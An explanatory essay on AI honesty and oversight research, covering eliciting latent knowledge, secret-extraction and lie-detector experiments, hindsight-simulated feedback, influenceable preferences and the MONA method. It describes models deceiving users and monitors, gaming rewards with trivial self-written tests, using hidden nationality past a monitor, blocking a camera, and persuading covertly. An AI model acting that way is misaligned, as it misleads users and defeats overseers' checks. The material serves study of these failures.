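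Harris and colleagues tested a simple variant of this idea. Their model received one-digit addition problems with a user's answer and had to classify the answer as correct or incorrect. When the user was wrong, disagreeing earned a reward of 1 and agreeing earned *s*, a measure of how suggestible the evaluator was. During training, *s* ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 and the prompt described the evaluator's suggestibility. The researchers then tested the model with a prompt describing the evaluator as not suggestible at all, a setting absent from training. The model agreed with wrong answers 22% of the time, compared with 48% for a model trained without the descriptions. But three of the nine training runs failed to reduce sycophancy.

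That is a short step beyond the training data, because honesty already scored better whenever *s* was below 1. In the paper's other experiment, no training example showed the desired behaviour. The model learned from political articles labelled as progressive or conservative, and the researchers then asked it for unbiased ones. It treated the two sides even-handedly in 65% of tests, compared with 50% without the labels. The original model did so in 82% of tests before any training on slanted articles. "Unbiased" also lies between the slants in the training data, whereas the SmartVault case requires a judge who sees more than anyone who supplied a label.

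### Narrow elicitation

Narrow elicitation, as Christiano and colleagues describe it, requires an honest reporter to answer only questions that already make sense to the person and have a clear answer, such as whether the camera is showing the real room. The reporter doesn't have to explain everything the predictor knows, which may include ideas that people have never had. If a robber uses unknown physics to fool the camera, the reporter can leave the physics unexplained, but it must not say that the camera is working normally.

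The questions are mostly about why things look the way they do. Suppose Alice asks Bob for the capital of France and he says "Paris". She assumes that he learned this at some point and remembers it. If a tiny machine in Bob's brain had worked out the answer and made him say it, "he learned it at school" would be false, and a good reporter must not give that explanation. But if Alice had asked for a random number and the machine had made him say seven, "it was random" would be acceptable, because Alice had no particular explanation in mind that the machine could make false.

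The same approach handles borderline cases. If an AI system assembles a strawberry atom by atom, people may disagree about whether it is really a strawberry. The reporter needn't decide, but it should not say that the strawberry grew on a plant.

Christiano and colleagues think that answers to such questions may be enough for people to use powerful AI safely. In their view, people need to know that they are alive, well and seeing the real world, and can leave harder questions about their goals to their wiser future selves. The approach offers less protection in a case like Nadia's, where a chatbot slowly changes what she wants without hiding anything from her. Christiano and colleagues treat subtle manipulation as a separate concern.

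### Experiments on hidden knowledge

Researchers can test part of the problem by planting a secret in a language model and trying to extract it. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use information while denying that they had it. One model gave hints about a secret word, another followed coded instructions, and a third gave advice that assumed the user was a woman (or, in a second version, a man). A smaller model then acted as an auditor and tried to guess the secret.

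The most effective techniques started a sentence for the model and let it finish, for example by beginning its reply with "My secret is:". With these techniques, the auditor succeeded more than 90% of the time on the coded instructions and the user's gender, though a blind guess about gender would be right half the time. None of the techniques worked well on the secret word. Examining the model's internal activity helped less, partly because a model can refuse to answer a question without using the secret. In an earlier draft, these internal methods had looked far better at finding the word because the researchers had not mixed unrelated conversations into the training, which left unrealistically clear traces.

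Planted secrets may be easier to find than those that arise in ordinary development. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) therefore used Chinese models whose developers had trained them to censor political subjects. These models often say false things when asked about the Tiananmen Square protests or the treatment of Uyghurs, but they sometimes answer correctly, so they evidently have the information.

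The researchers trained the models to be honest about unrelated matters, for instance by admitting to an earlier deception. Over ten attempts at each question, one model's answers included 26% of the relevant facts before this training and 73% after it. The training data contained nothing about the censored subjects, so the model must have learned the facts earlier. But it may not have become more honest in general. Training on a standard set of ordinary conversations also made the models' answers more truthful, possibly because it undid some of the censorship training. Training on the same questions with responses written by a DeepSeek model made the models' answers less truthful. None of the techniques eliminated false answers.

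The censored models were also good at spotting their own falsehoods. When the researchers showed a model its own answer, said another model had written it, and asked whether it was accurate, the verdicts were nearly as good as an uncensored model's. When asked directly to confess, the smaller of the two main models did so more often after truthful answers than after false ones.

Another approach is to look for signs of lying inside the model. A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity and estimates, for example, whether the model believes what it is saying. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tested probes and other detectors at Britain's AI Security Institute. They compared models told to lie with models that had learned a secret in training. One model's secret was that its user was a woman. It used feminine forms when translating the user's sentences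 into French, but when asked, it said it had no information about the user's gender.

The table gives each detector's balanced accuracy, which is the average of its success rates on lies and on honest answers. Guessing scores 0.50.

| Detector | Instructed lies | Trained-in secrets |
|---|---|---|
| Probe that reads the answer itself | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe that reads the reply to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
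| Classifier that uses answers to 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

When Cooney and colleagues gave the gender secret to a model as an instruction, the "did you lie?" probe scored 0.85. Its lower score on the trained models therefore seems to come from the training rather than the kind of secret. The other two detectors did poorly on the gender secret whether it was instructed or trained in. On instructed lies, all the detectors tended to work better with more capable subject models, but the researchers did not test whether this holds for trained-in secrets.

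A different model that read the subject's written reasoning scored 0.82 on the trained-in secrets. That score is inflated because the researchers kept only the cases where the written reasoning showed the hidden belief. They needed proof that the subject believed the secret, and any such proof makes the lie detectable by at least one method. A model that could control what its reasoning revealed would be harder to catch.

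Cooney and colleagues also reran an earlier study in which a probe had caught at least 96% of lies with a false-alarm rate of 1%. They found an error in how the study's code set the threshold, and after they corrected it, the probe caught 73%.

Detectors also tend to learn the features of particular lies. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) collected about 200,000 examples from open models, including flattery, invented explanations and deliberate underperformance at chess, and trained models to say whether they had lied. They scored each detector by how often it rated a random lie as more suspicious than a random honest answer, which is 0.5 for guessing. Training raised this score from 0.60 to 0.95 on kinds of lie in the training data, but it reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on new kinds. EleutherAI found a worse failure when it tested five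 probes, each of which gave significantly reversed signals on at least one unfamiliar set of examples.

In some of these cases, the model may not have been lying. Hopkins and colleagues showed the model examples in which the starred answer was right, then put a star beside a wrong answer. The model picked the starred answer and justified it without mentioning the star. The part of the model that wrote the explanation may have had no information about why the model chose that answer. If so, honesty training would not bring out the real reason. When the researchers had another model recheck their labels, about a quarter changed.

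Asking a capable model worked better than training a small one. Qwen3-235B, the largest model Hopkins and colleagues tested, scored 0.98 to 0.99 on its own lies without special training. Like the censored models, their models did better when the question was about another AI's answer. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) instead trains models to report behaviours they have learned, and finds that this carries over to new behaviours much better than an earlier method. It does not settle whether the models have any special access to facts about themselves.

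In all these experiments, somebody already knew the secret and could check the answer. The secrets were also easy to put into words, since they concerned a user's gender or a well-documented historical event. The results are good evidence that models can contain information their answers leave out, and that people can often extract it. They are much weaker evidence about the SmartVault, where no person could confirm the answer and the predictor's information might not fit human concepts.

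Using a detector to decide what to reward creates a further problem. *Avoiding AI Deception*, a study from the research organisation FAR.AI, examined a scheme in which a lie detector helps people label a model's answers during training. The study explains that the model still has an incentive to lie, because a lie that people like gets the highest reward if the detector misses it. As with the tampering detector in the apple experiment, training could then favour evasion, which would also make later detectors useless.

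### How strict a solution has to be

Christiano and colleagues reject a method if they can describe one plausible predictor for which it fails, however unlikely that predictor is. This standard may be too strict, because a real model won't reason with a tidy Bayes net, and a method that fails on an imaginary model may work on every model anyone builds. Christiano and colleagues report that many machine-learning researchers are sceptical of such theoretical work because it has poor feedback and little connection to actual risks. The optimists they describe expect honesty on easy questions to carry over to hard ones, or expect people to manage with weaker AI systems, whose work people can follow, until those systems help find something better.

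Christiano and colleagues defend the strict standard mainly because they fear that a method that works on systems of roughly human ability may stop working soon after systems surpass that level, and that there may be little warning before the danger is close. They would rather have a method that works however capable the system becomes and whatever it learns. They also find the worst case quicker to study, because they can try many methods on paper in the time it takes to run one experiment. In 2021 Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%.

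The objection is reasonable about which predictors are likely, since none of the counterexamples comes from a real model, and the censored models' knowledge came out in ordinary language. It is weaker about plans, because a wide search would find a reporter's rare mistakes just as Arthur's search finds Hugh's. A developer might reasonably accept a method that would fail on some strange predictor nobody will build, but not one that misses even one faked plan in a thousand when a search program picks the plan.

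## Judging after the consequences are shown

Some outcomes are hidden only at first. A shopper who asks a chatbot which television to buy will learn whether the advice was true when the television arrives. But raters usually score a chatbot as soon as the conversation ends, before anyone has acted on its advice. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2026) still used human judges but had them give their scores after the purchase.

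### A simulated purchase before the rating

Waiting for real consequences would be slow, and letting people come to harm so that a chatbot can learn from it would be wrong. Liang and colleagues therefore simulate the consequences, and call the method reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. It has four steps:

1. The adviser, which is the chatbot in training, answers a user's questions.
2. A simulated user decides what to do.
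3. A world model, which predicts what happens next, generates the result of that decision.
4. An evaluator, either a person or another model, sees the result and rates the advice.

Write *z* for the user's state of mind after the conversation, *s* for the state of the world, and *U*(*s*, *z*) for how well things will go for a user who acts on *z* when the world is in state *s*. An immediate rating reflects the foresight value:

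*V*(foresight) = Σ *b*(*s* | *z*) × *U*(*s*, *z*)

where *b*(*s* | *z*) is the probability the user gives to *s* after listening to the adviser. The new method estimates the hindsight value:

*V*(hindsight) = Σ *w*(*s*) × *U*(*s*, *z*)

where *w*(*s*) is the world model's probability. The conversation still affects what the user does, but it no longer affects the estimate of how that will turn out.

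Suppose, with invented numbers, that a customer needs a television with 8K resolution. One that has it is worth 1 to the customer, and one that lacks it is worth −1. The world model gives a certain television a 10% chance of having it. If the adviser says that it definitely does, the customer becomes 95% sure and buys it. The foresight value is

0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−1) = 0.90

and the hindsight value is

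0.10 × 1 + 0.90 × (−1) = −0.80

If the adviser admits it doesn't know, the customer leaves without buying and both values are 0. An immediate rating rewards the false claim, while a hindsight rating rewards the admission.

Liang and colleagues argue that this works even with an inaccurate world model. Developers can keep the conversation out of the world model's prompt, so nothing the adviser says can improve the forecast. That removes the incentive to create false hopes, but the adviser can still gain by steering customers towards products that the world model overrates. If the world model wrongly gave this television a 90% chance of having 8K, the false claim would earn 0.80 in hindsight too.

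### The shopping experiments

Liang and colleagues trained two small Llama models as advisers. A larger Llama model served as the customer, the world model and the evaluator. Each customer had one absolute requirement and chose among three products. The customer had to ask about the products' features, which the adviser could see in full.

True utility was 0 if the customer bought nothing and −1 if the product lacked the required feature. Otherwise it was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. In one case, the customer needed 8K resolution, and two televisions had it, at $1,438 and $1,860. Buying the more expensive one would score 1,438 / 1,860 = 0.77. An adviser trained on immediate ratings said that a third television, at $1,010, also had 8K, although its listing gave no resolution. The customer bought it. The adviser trained with hindsight recommended the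 $1,438 television.

These are the results for the older of the two advisers. Satisfaction runs from −1 to 1.

| Training method | When the evaluator judged | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning with a reward model | Straight after the conversation | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Reinforcement learning with a reward model | After the simulated result | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Directly on the evaluator's comparisons | Straight after the conversation | 0.95 | −0.51 |
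| Directly on the evaluator's comparisons | After the simulated result | 0.35 | 0.18 |

With immediate ratings, satisfaction rose throughout training while true utility fell. On average, customers would have done better buying nothing. Advisers for restaurants and online courses showed the same pattern. When the researchers used the adviser's own small model as the world model, reinforcement learning still reached a true utility of 0.12, so a rough simulation was enough for this task.

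The training also affected answers unrelated to shopping. On a set of tests for made-up information, a newer Llama model averaged 0.44 before training, 0.43 after training on immediate ratings and 0.50 after training with hindsight.

To check the results with people, the researchers recruited 200 participants for ten shopping scenarios. In each scenario, ten people used an adviser trained on immediate ratings and ten used one trained with hindsight. Participants asked about features and prices, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. The buyers then learned whether the product had the required feature. Everyone rated the service again, and the buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

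| | Ordinary RLHF | Hindsight simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret | 64% | 23% |

A company that compared the two advisers by their immediate ratings would have seen almost no difference, with the worse one rated slightly higher. Among people who used the RLHF adviser, immediate ratings did not correlate significantly with true utility.

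The test was favourable to hindsight, though. The buyers learned at once, and with certainty, the fact that mattered most to the utility score. They were also shopping to meet a requirement that the researchers had given them.

The training also depended on a model's judgement. In a separate study, Liang and colleagues had 30 people compare two advisers in each of ten scenarios, and the model's choice matched the majority's in all ten. This is encouraging, but with only ten scenarios, the true rate of agreement could be as low as about 70%.

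### What the simulation leaves out

A customer who sees the result of their choice still learns nothing about the alternatives. In one example from Liang and colleagues, a customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $950 and $770, but the hindsight-trained adviser mentioned only the more expensive one. The customer bought it, and the simulated result showed only that the racks adjusted. True utility was 770 / 950 = 0.81, but the customer saw nothing that revealed the loss. When the researchers gave the simulated customer full information, satisfaction came closer to true utility, but real customers rarely get that much information.

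The simulation also has to stop somewhere. Liang and colleagues prove that ignoring everything after *N* steps changes the difference in value between two policies by at most

γᴺ⁺¹ × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ)

where γ sets how much later rewards count. As a share of the largest difference possible over an unlimited future, this is simply γᴺ⁺¹. If the simulation covers 20 steps, the share it might miss is 11% when γ is 0.9 and 81% when γ is 0.99. Twenty steps are plenty for a television, whose resolution is obvious on the first evening, but could miss most of what matters about a choice of career.

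The proof assumes that the user's preferences stay the same throughout. That assumption becomes less safe the further ahead the judgement is, so a longer simulation may not solve the problem.

### Judges who have changed

Before people judge the consequences of its actions, an AI system may deceive them, change what they want, or even kill some of them. If a plan kills ten out of 100 people and delights the other 90, every rating will be excellent because only the survivors can give one.

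A change in what people want, as in Nadia's case, is the hardest of these to deal with. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of Bob, whom an AI system can turn into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy theories. Bob as he is now rates each showing at −100. Once converted, he rates each at +100. The total for three showings therefore depends on which Bob is judging:

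| Judge | Total |
|---|---|
| Bob as he was at the start | −100 − 100 − 100 = −300 |
| Bob as he is at each moment | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 |
| Bob as he is at the end | 100 + 100 + 100 = 300 |

Judging at the end gives the system the strongest incentive to convert him, because his original objection no longer counts. Converting him would raise the system's score even if there were only one showing. Carroll and colleagues think ordinary RLHF resembles this case, because annotators compare answers after reading them, and may have been influenced by what they read.

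Judging by Bob's original standards has the opposite fault. If he starts out as a conspiracy theorist, the system scores best by keeping him one, and by converting him back if he changes his mind. In another example, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life. An assistant that follows his present ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, so a hindsight rating would be the better guide.

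Carroll and colleagues compared eight rules for deciding whose standards count. They found that each rule either encouraged influence that people might object to or was too cautious to be useful. One of the cautious rules lets the system act only if every version of the person would prefer the result to having no system, so in Bob's case the system would do nothing.

Hindsight can be used more modestly, to block a plan rather than to set the goal. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes that the person, judging by their final preferences, should not disapprove of the course of events by more than a set amount. This is one condition among several, and it gives the system no reason to seek higher and higher ratings. But a plan that converts Bob would meet it, because it relies on his preferences after the conversion, so some other condition has to protect the original Bob.

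Some evidence suggests that people stand by choices an AI system has steered them into. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 people chose an e-book from a large catalogue in which the researchers had marked a random fifth of the titles as sponsored. With an ordinary search page that placed sponsored books near the top, 22.4% of people chose one, compared with 61.2% with a chatbot told to promote them. When the researchers told the chatbot to hide its intent, 40.7% chose a sponsored book, and few people could tell which books it was promoting.

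Participants could then keep the book or take a dollar. About a third kept the book, whichever version they had used. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, participants could choose again. In the groups that had used a persuasive chatbot, the share who kept the book fell by only about five percentage points, or roughly a seventh.

In the television study, by contrast, the buyers learned that the product lacked something they needed, and the average rating of the RLHF adviser fell by more than a point. Salvi and colleagues' participants learned only that somebody had wanted them to choose a particular book. People therefore seem good at recognizing false claims in hindsight, but much worse at recognizing influence over what they want.

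The book experiment doesn't prove that the persuasion caused harm. The sponsored titles were chosen at random, so many people may have got a book they liked just as much. Nobody had read their book yet, either. In a different kind of task, *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) found that personalised advice changed what people did while their opinion of the AI stayed largely the same. A developer who collected only those opinions would not have noticed the influence.

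### Showing the future to a judge in the present

A developer can show someone the consequences of an action and ask them to judge it, without waiting for judgments from the people who live through those consequences. In the SmartVault example, a person judges the forecast footage before the plan has affected them.

Jonathan Uesato argues in *Importance of foresight evaluations within ELK* that people must give this verdict before the plans are carried out. If the developer carried out the plans and asked people afterwards how they felt, training would favour plans that manipulate those people into giving good ratings, even if a reporter answered every question about the cameras honestly.

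Christiano and colleagues illustrate the danger with an advertisement. A brilliant marketer who wants the world to contain more paperclips makes a ten-second advert, and five years later a viewer decides to devote their life to making paperclips. When asked at that point, the viewer says that everything has turned out wonderfully. The cameras are working and the viewer really is happy, so a truthful reporter has no tampering to report. But the viewer would have rejected that life if they had seen a forecast of it before watching the advert.

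Another benefit of asking in advance, which Farquhar and colleagues stress, is that the agent learns to plan ahead only in ways that make sense to the overseer.

A judgement made in advance can still come to depend on later ones. The paperclip future is easy to reject because it is absurd, but a real future with advanced AI might contain technologies, beliefs and customs that nobody today understands. A baffled judge might pick the future whose inhabitants look happiest. Manipulation can also make people happy, so the judge would be leaving the decision to people the system could manipulate. The same problem arises if the forecast consists mainly of reports that people in the future will write about their own lives.

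Uesato suggests addressing the first problem by strengthening the present-day judge, for example with AI models that debate what a forecast means. But that judge would still have to understand a world that may be decades away. Forecasting camera footage instead of written reports helps with the second problem.

### A chain of judges

In an appendix on defining a utility function, Christiano and colleagues suggest reaching the distant future in short steps. They assume that the problem of eliciting latent knowledge has a solution, so that an AI system answers simple questions about its forecasts truthfully. The procedure is roughly this:

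1. I look at the versions of myself who might exist in 24 hours, depending on what the system does. I ask whether each has eaten, is unhurt and is living a normal life.
2. I choose the one I would most trust to decide what happens next. If I am about to die, or somebody else would choose more wisely, I can pick another person.
3. The system predicts whom that delegate would choose in turn, and repeats this many times.
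4. The last delegate, who has had a long time to learn, judges the large consequences that I can't. The system takes the action that it predicts this delegate would like best.

If each step is a year, someone in 2029 judges whether life in 2030 will go well. We trust that person because someone in 2028 looked ahead to 2029 and judged that life would go well then, and so on back to the present. Each judge looks only one year ahead, at a world much like their own, and gives a verdict before living in it. This way, we don't need people in 2026 to judge life in 2030, or have to take the word of the people living in 2030.

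The system can keep people safe, gather resources useful for almost any purpose, and wait for instructions, so it doesn't need to know in advance what the last delegate will want. Christiano and colleagues assume that keeping people safe and fairly happy is relatively easy, and that the people in the chain reason sensibly. They describe the proposal as rough and say it is not at all clear that it would lead to a good outcome.

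### How the chain could break

Christiano and colleagues compare the procedure to a bucket brigade, and accept that small errors at each step could send it off course. Suppose each yearly judgement has a 1% chance of approving a successor who shouldn't be trusted, and the chain never recovers from such a mistake. The chance that it is still sound after ten years is

0.99¹⁰ = 90%

Shorter steps are easier to judge, but there are more of them. With daily steps and a 0.01% chance of error per step, the chance of making no errors in ten years is only 69%. Daily judgements would need an error rate below about 0.003% to do better than yearly ones.

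In those figures, each mistake is a separate accident, but a chain could also drift without anyone making an obvious mistake. If Nadia's chatbot had lowered her rating of an evening with friends by a tenth of a point a month, the fall from 8 to 5 would have taken two and a half years, and no monthly judge would have seen a change worth objecting to. Nadia as she was at the start would have objected strongly to the total change. Yet a rule against large total changes would also stop people from growing wiser, which is the purpose of the chain.

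Manipulation can also pass a check and take effect later. The viewer of the paperclip advert seems fine after 24 hours. Christiano and colleagues propose comparing many possible futures that seem equally good today. In nearly all of them, the viewer sees a different advert and never comes to care about paperclips. The one future in which the viewer does come to care about them is an outlier, so the system can give it little weight without knowing how the advert worked.

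Christiano and colleagues point out a case where comparing futures goes wrong. Suppose that small changes to the air people breathe would slowly drive them mad, in ways that are hard to notice. Most possible atmospheres would then lead to madness, and the sane future would be the outlier. Christiano and colleagues would therefore also favour conditions close to those that humans are adapted to. Comparing futures also requires the system to work out what would have happened if other people, including hostile ones, had acted differently. They don't know whether it could do this reliably.

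The system itself may also manipulate people, since pleasing future people may be easier than serving them well. To prevent this, Christiano and colleagues would have a person in one possible future use the system's forecasts to judge a different possible future. Making people easy to please would then not raise the score of the future they live in. But the judge's preferences may differ from those of everyone in that future, and the judge would have to understand a world that might be very unlike their own.

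They defend the chain mainly by arguing that ordinary life already works this way. People decide every day whom to listen to and what to read, which helps determine who they will be tomorrow. The comparison is fair for the judges, but nobody in ordinary life chooses a successor by searching widely through possible futures. Such a search would tend to find the candidates whom today's judge overrates. Offering each judge only a few candidates would reduce this danger, but would also rule out some of the plans that make a powerful system worth having.

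## Approval combined with short-sighted training

The chain of judges divides a long future into steps that a person can assess one at a time. Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind divide an AI system's training in a similar way, using a method called MONA (myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval). MONA optimises only one step ahead, so it rewards longer-term planning only where an overseer expects a step to be useful later.

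### The objective

Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action at time *t* that leads to the highest expected value of

*r*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ) + γ*r*(*s*ₜ₊₁, *a*ₜ₊₁) + γ²*r*(*s*ₜ₊₂, *a*ₜ₊₂) + …

MONA keeps the first term and replaces all the others with advance approval:

*r*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ) + *A*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ)

Here *r* is the immediate reward, and *A* works much like Hugh's rating in Christiano's approval-directed agents. In practice, a single score can cover both terms.

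Farquhar and colleagues prove a theorem about how MONA changes the agent's control incentives, using the same kind of causal diagram as Everitt and colleagues. Under ordinary training, arrows run from an action through all later states to all later rewards. Those rewards all count towards the action's score, so the agent can have a control incentive over all of them. Under MONA, the action still affects what happens later, but later rewards no longer count towards its score, so the agent has a control incentive only over the immediate state, the immediate reward and the approval.

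An agent trained this way can still gain by misleading the overseer about the step it is proposing, but not by making the overseer more lenient toward later steps.

An agent that looks only one step ahead can still exceed the overseer's skill. Suppose the approval for each of a chess program's possible moves accurately estimates how well a certain grandmaster would do from the resulting position. On each turn, the program picks the move with the highest estimate. Farquhar and colleagues show that such an agent does at least as well as the expert, and it can do better, whereas perfect imitation would only match the expert. If the approval instead assumes the best possible play after each move, the program plays as well as possible.

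### Single-step and multi-step reward hacking

In single-step reward hacking, the agent gets a high reward for one undesired action, such as giving a flattering answer. In multi-step reward hacking, the high total reward depends on at least two steps, each necessary but not enough on its own, such as blocking a security camera and then taking what it guards.

MONA addresses only multi-step reward hacking. For example, blocking a camera earns no immediate reward. Ordinary training reinforces it because of the reward that follows, but MONA reinforces it only if the overseer approves of it. A flattering answer gets its high rating immediately, so MONA reinforces it as much as ordinary training does. RLHF for chatbots is already close to MONA when raters score one answer at a time, and it still produces sycophancy.

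Farquhar and colleagues consider this worthwhile because single-step hacks are usually easier to detect and prevent. One action gives an agent fewer ways to interfere with its own evaluation than a long sequence does, and is less likely to lead to a situation no human has seen before. This argument depends on the size of a step, and MONA offers almost no protection if a single step is "run the company for a year". They recommend making each step as large as the overseer can judge accurately, while keeping it safely below the size at which the agent could do unacceptable damage. For a very capable agent, that could be a very small step.

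### An agent that writes its own tests

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three experiments. Both methods used the same scores and differed only in whether training credited earlier actions with later rewards.

In the first experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model solved short programming problems by writing ten tests and then a program to pass them. Another copy of the model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. The program's reward depended on how many of the model's own tests it passed, with a small penalty for length. The researchers wanted to imitate work such as a large research project, where people may need an AI's help to define success.

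Some invented numbers show why the two methods lead to different behaviour. Suppose that thorough tests and trivial tests both score 0.9 for correctness, and that the agent's program would pass 70% of the thorough tests or all of the trivial ones. The test score has a tenth of the weight of the program score, as in the experiment. The totals are

thorough tests: 0.09 + 0.70 = 0.79

trivial tests: 0.09 + 1.00 = 1.09

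Ordinary training credits the test-writing step with the total reward, so it favours trivial tests. MONA credits that step with 0.09 whether or not the tests are trivial, which gives trivial tests no advantage.

After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. On a list-sorting problem, it tested only the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which is already in order, and its program returned the list unchanged. The agent trained with MONA wrote a program that sorted the list. It earned less of the measured reward than the ordinary agent but did better on high-quality tests that were not used in training. Both agents had tried trivial tests during training, but only ordinary training reinforced them.

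As in the calculation, though, MONA's scores gave the agent no reason to write thorough tests either. It probably wrote reasonable tests because the original model already tended to. If the judge had found simple tests correct more often than complicated ones, MONA would have pushed the agent towards simple tests too.

The agent also sometimes cheated within a single step, by writing a program that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. The length penalty made such programs score worse than programs that solved the task. Without the penalty, MONA alone would not have discouraged them.

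Gemini was already good at these problems, so the researchers had to create room for improvement by telling it to act as a bad programmer and write incorrect solutions. They then trained it to do better. They believe this subtly affected what it learned.

### Loan decisions without nationality

In the second experiment, the same kind of model reviewed invented loan applications. It first rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the applicant after reading only the rewritten version. A monitoring model penalised any mention or hint of nationality in the rewritten version.

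The researchers built the data so that ignoring nationality would cost the agent reward. The correct decision, according to the labels, matched the applicant's cash flow in 70% of cases and the applicant's nationality in all of them. A decision that agreed with the label earned 1, and one that disagreed earned −1. An agent that followed the rules could therefore average at most

0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4

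The ordinary agent scored well above this limit, although the monitor found almost nothing to penalise. To confirm the cause, the researchers changed the nationality in each application and left everything else the same. The ordinary agent's reward fell sharply, so its decisions had depended on nationality. The agent trained with MONA scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality did not affect its score.

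The monitor's penalty did not teach the ordinary agent to leave nationality out of its text while using it in its decisions. In one experiment, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's score, which rewarded the agent for mentioning nationality, but the agent behaved the same way. They suspect the model already tended not to mention nationality before this training began. Leaving a monitor out of training therefore does not guarantee that a model will state its real reasons.

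Farquhar and colleagues tested whether this hack really took two steps by having a frozen model, one that no longer learns, make the decisions on the ordinary agent's rewritten applications. Early in training, the frozen model did nearly as well as the agent, so the hack didn't yet require the agent's two steps to work together. Later, the agent increasingly outperformed the frozen model, so it had learned to coordinate the two steps. MONA prevented both versions of the hack because the reward for the decision never reached the rewriting step.

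Scoring individual steps, which worked well in mathematics, does not prevent multi-step hacking if an early step still earns credit for the final result. The ordinary agents in both experiments received a score for every step, but training added the scores together, so it favoured steps that looked acceptable and also led to a high reward later.

### A camera that can be blocked

The third experiment used a small grid with two boxes and a hole. The agent earned 1 for each box it pushed into the hole and lost 0.01 for every move. A camera watched the hole and ended the episode when it saw a box go in, because the researchers wanted the agent to push in only one. But the agent could put a box in front of the camera and then push both boxes into the hole. If the honest solution takes 5 moves and the hack takes 15 (the numbers of moves are invented), they earn

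honest: 1 − 0.05 = 0.95

hack: 2 − 0.15 = 1.85

With ordinary training, the agent learned the hack. For MONA, the researchers calculated approval from a program that solved the task as intended, and an agent that looked one step ahead learned to push in a single box.

They then varied how far ahead the agent looked and added random errors to the approval. Agents that looked further ahead were more likely to block the camera. When the approval contained large errors, very short-sighted agents often failed at the task, but agents with at least one intermediate horizon still performed well without hacking. Without approval, the agent had to look further ahead to solve the task.

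A developer can compromise between MONA and ordinary training by counting the real rewards for the next few steps and using approval for everything after that. But the effects of a longer horizon are hard to predict. In one of the MONA paper's theoretical examples, an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 in total, while one that looks two steps ahead earns −91.

MONA also removed a hack that an agent had already learned. The researchers started with an agent that always blocked the camera, and MONA trained it to stop in about as many steps as it took to train an agent on the task from scratch. Because this agent was already using the hack, a failure to discover it can't explain the result, which is good evidence that MONA changes what training reinforces.

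The researchers designed all three environments to elicit multi-step hacking, so the results don't show how common it is elsewhere. Another environment, in which two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, produced no clear result. The researchers expected ordinary training to teach the agents to collude. The agents tried various ways of colluding but eventually went back to competing, as they did under MONA.

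### When approval depends on what happens

An overseer who can't tell whether a step is useful might try it and see what happens. Farquhar and colleagues tested this with the loan applications. After the agent rewrote an application, a frozen model made the loan decision, and the reward for that decision served as the approval for the rewrite. Training was still myopic, and the agent could not coordinate its rewriting with the later decision because the frozen model made that decision.

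The hack returned when the agent learned to write versions that led the frozen model to decide by nationality, and changing the applicant's nationality again changed the decisions. Like decoupled approval, the method separates the agent's score from its own later behaviour. But the agent can still learn to influence whoever completes the task, so short-sighted training isn't enough if the approval comes from outcomes.

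The paper lists six ways to produce approval, roughly from safest to least safe:

| How the overseer arrives at the approval | What training can reward |
|---|---|
| 1. Predicts how they would finish the task themselves after this step | Only steps that would help the overseer do the task |
| 2. Predicts how useful the step will be if the agent continues | Plans that the overseer can follow but might not have devised |
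| 3. Asks a stronger predictor, such as a research team | Plans that only the predictor understands |
| 4. Finishes the task, in a simulator or in reality, and uses the result | Hacks that the overseer might complete without noticing |
| 5. Has the agent finish the task in a simulator | Hacks that work in the simulator |
| 6. Has the agent finish the task in reality | Every hack that ordinary training can reward |

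In the first method, the overseer has to be able to complete the whole plan, which rules out many good ideas. The second method relaxes this requirement, since people can often evaluate a plan that they couldn't have made or carried out. Farquhar and colleagues expect the second method to be the right choice in many cases, and used approval of this kind in their main experiments.

With the third method, the overseer depends on the predictor's honesty as well as its skill. Suppose the overseer of the loan agent sets up a prediction market, where traders bet on the reward the agent will earn. The traders might notice that a rewritten application reveals the applicant's nationality and correctly bet on a high reward. They have no reason to tell the overseer why, so the overseer sees only a favourable forecast and approves the step.

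The fourth method fails if the agent can nudge the overseer into completing the hack, as it nudged the frozen model. The fifth gives the agent nearly the same incentives as ordinary training, but the agent can't learn to exploit anything the simulator leaves out. The sixth turns MONA into ordinary reinforcement learning and offers no protection.

This order comes from reasoning about incentives. Farquhar and colleagues tested only some of the methods and left it to others to find out which best balances safety and performance in realistic work.

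### Approval from a trained model

In the camera experiment, the approval came from a program that already knew the intended solution. Developers would rarely have such a program for a real task, so they would probably need to train a model to provide the approval. Heath (2026) made a first attempt at this in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, using the original researchers' public code.

In the published MONA reference runs, the agent with ordinary training hacked in 91.5% of cases and did what the researchers intended in 7.7%. The agent trained with MONA and perfect approval never hacked and did what they intended in 99.9%. These figures come from data files released with the original code, so they are not an independent replication.

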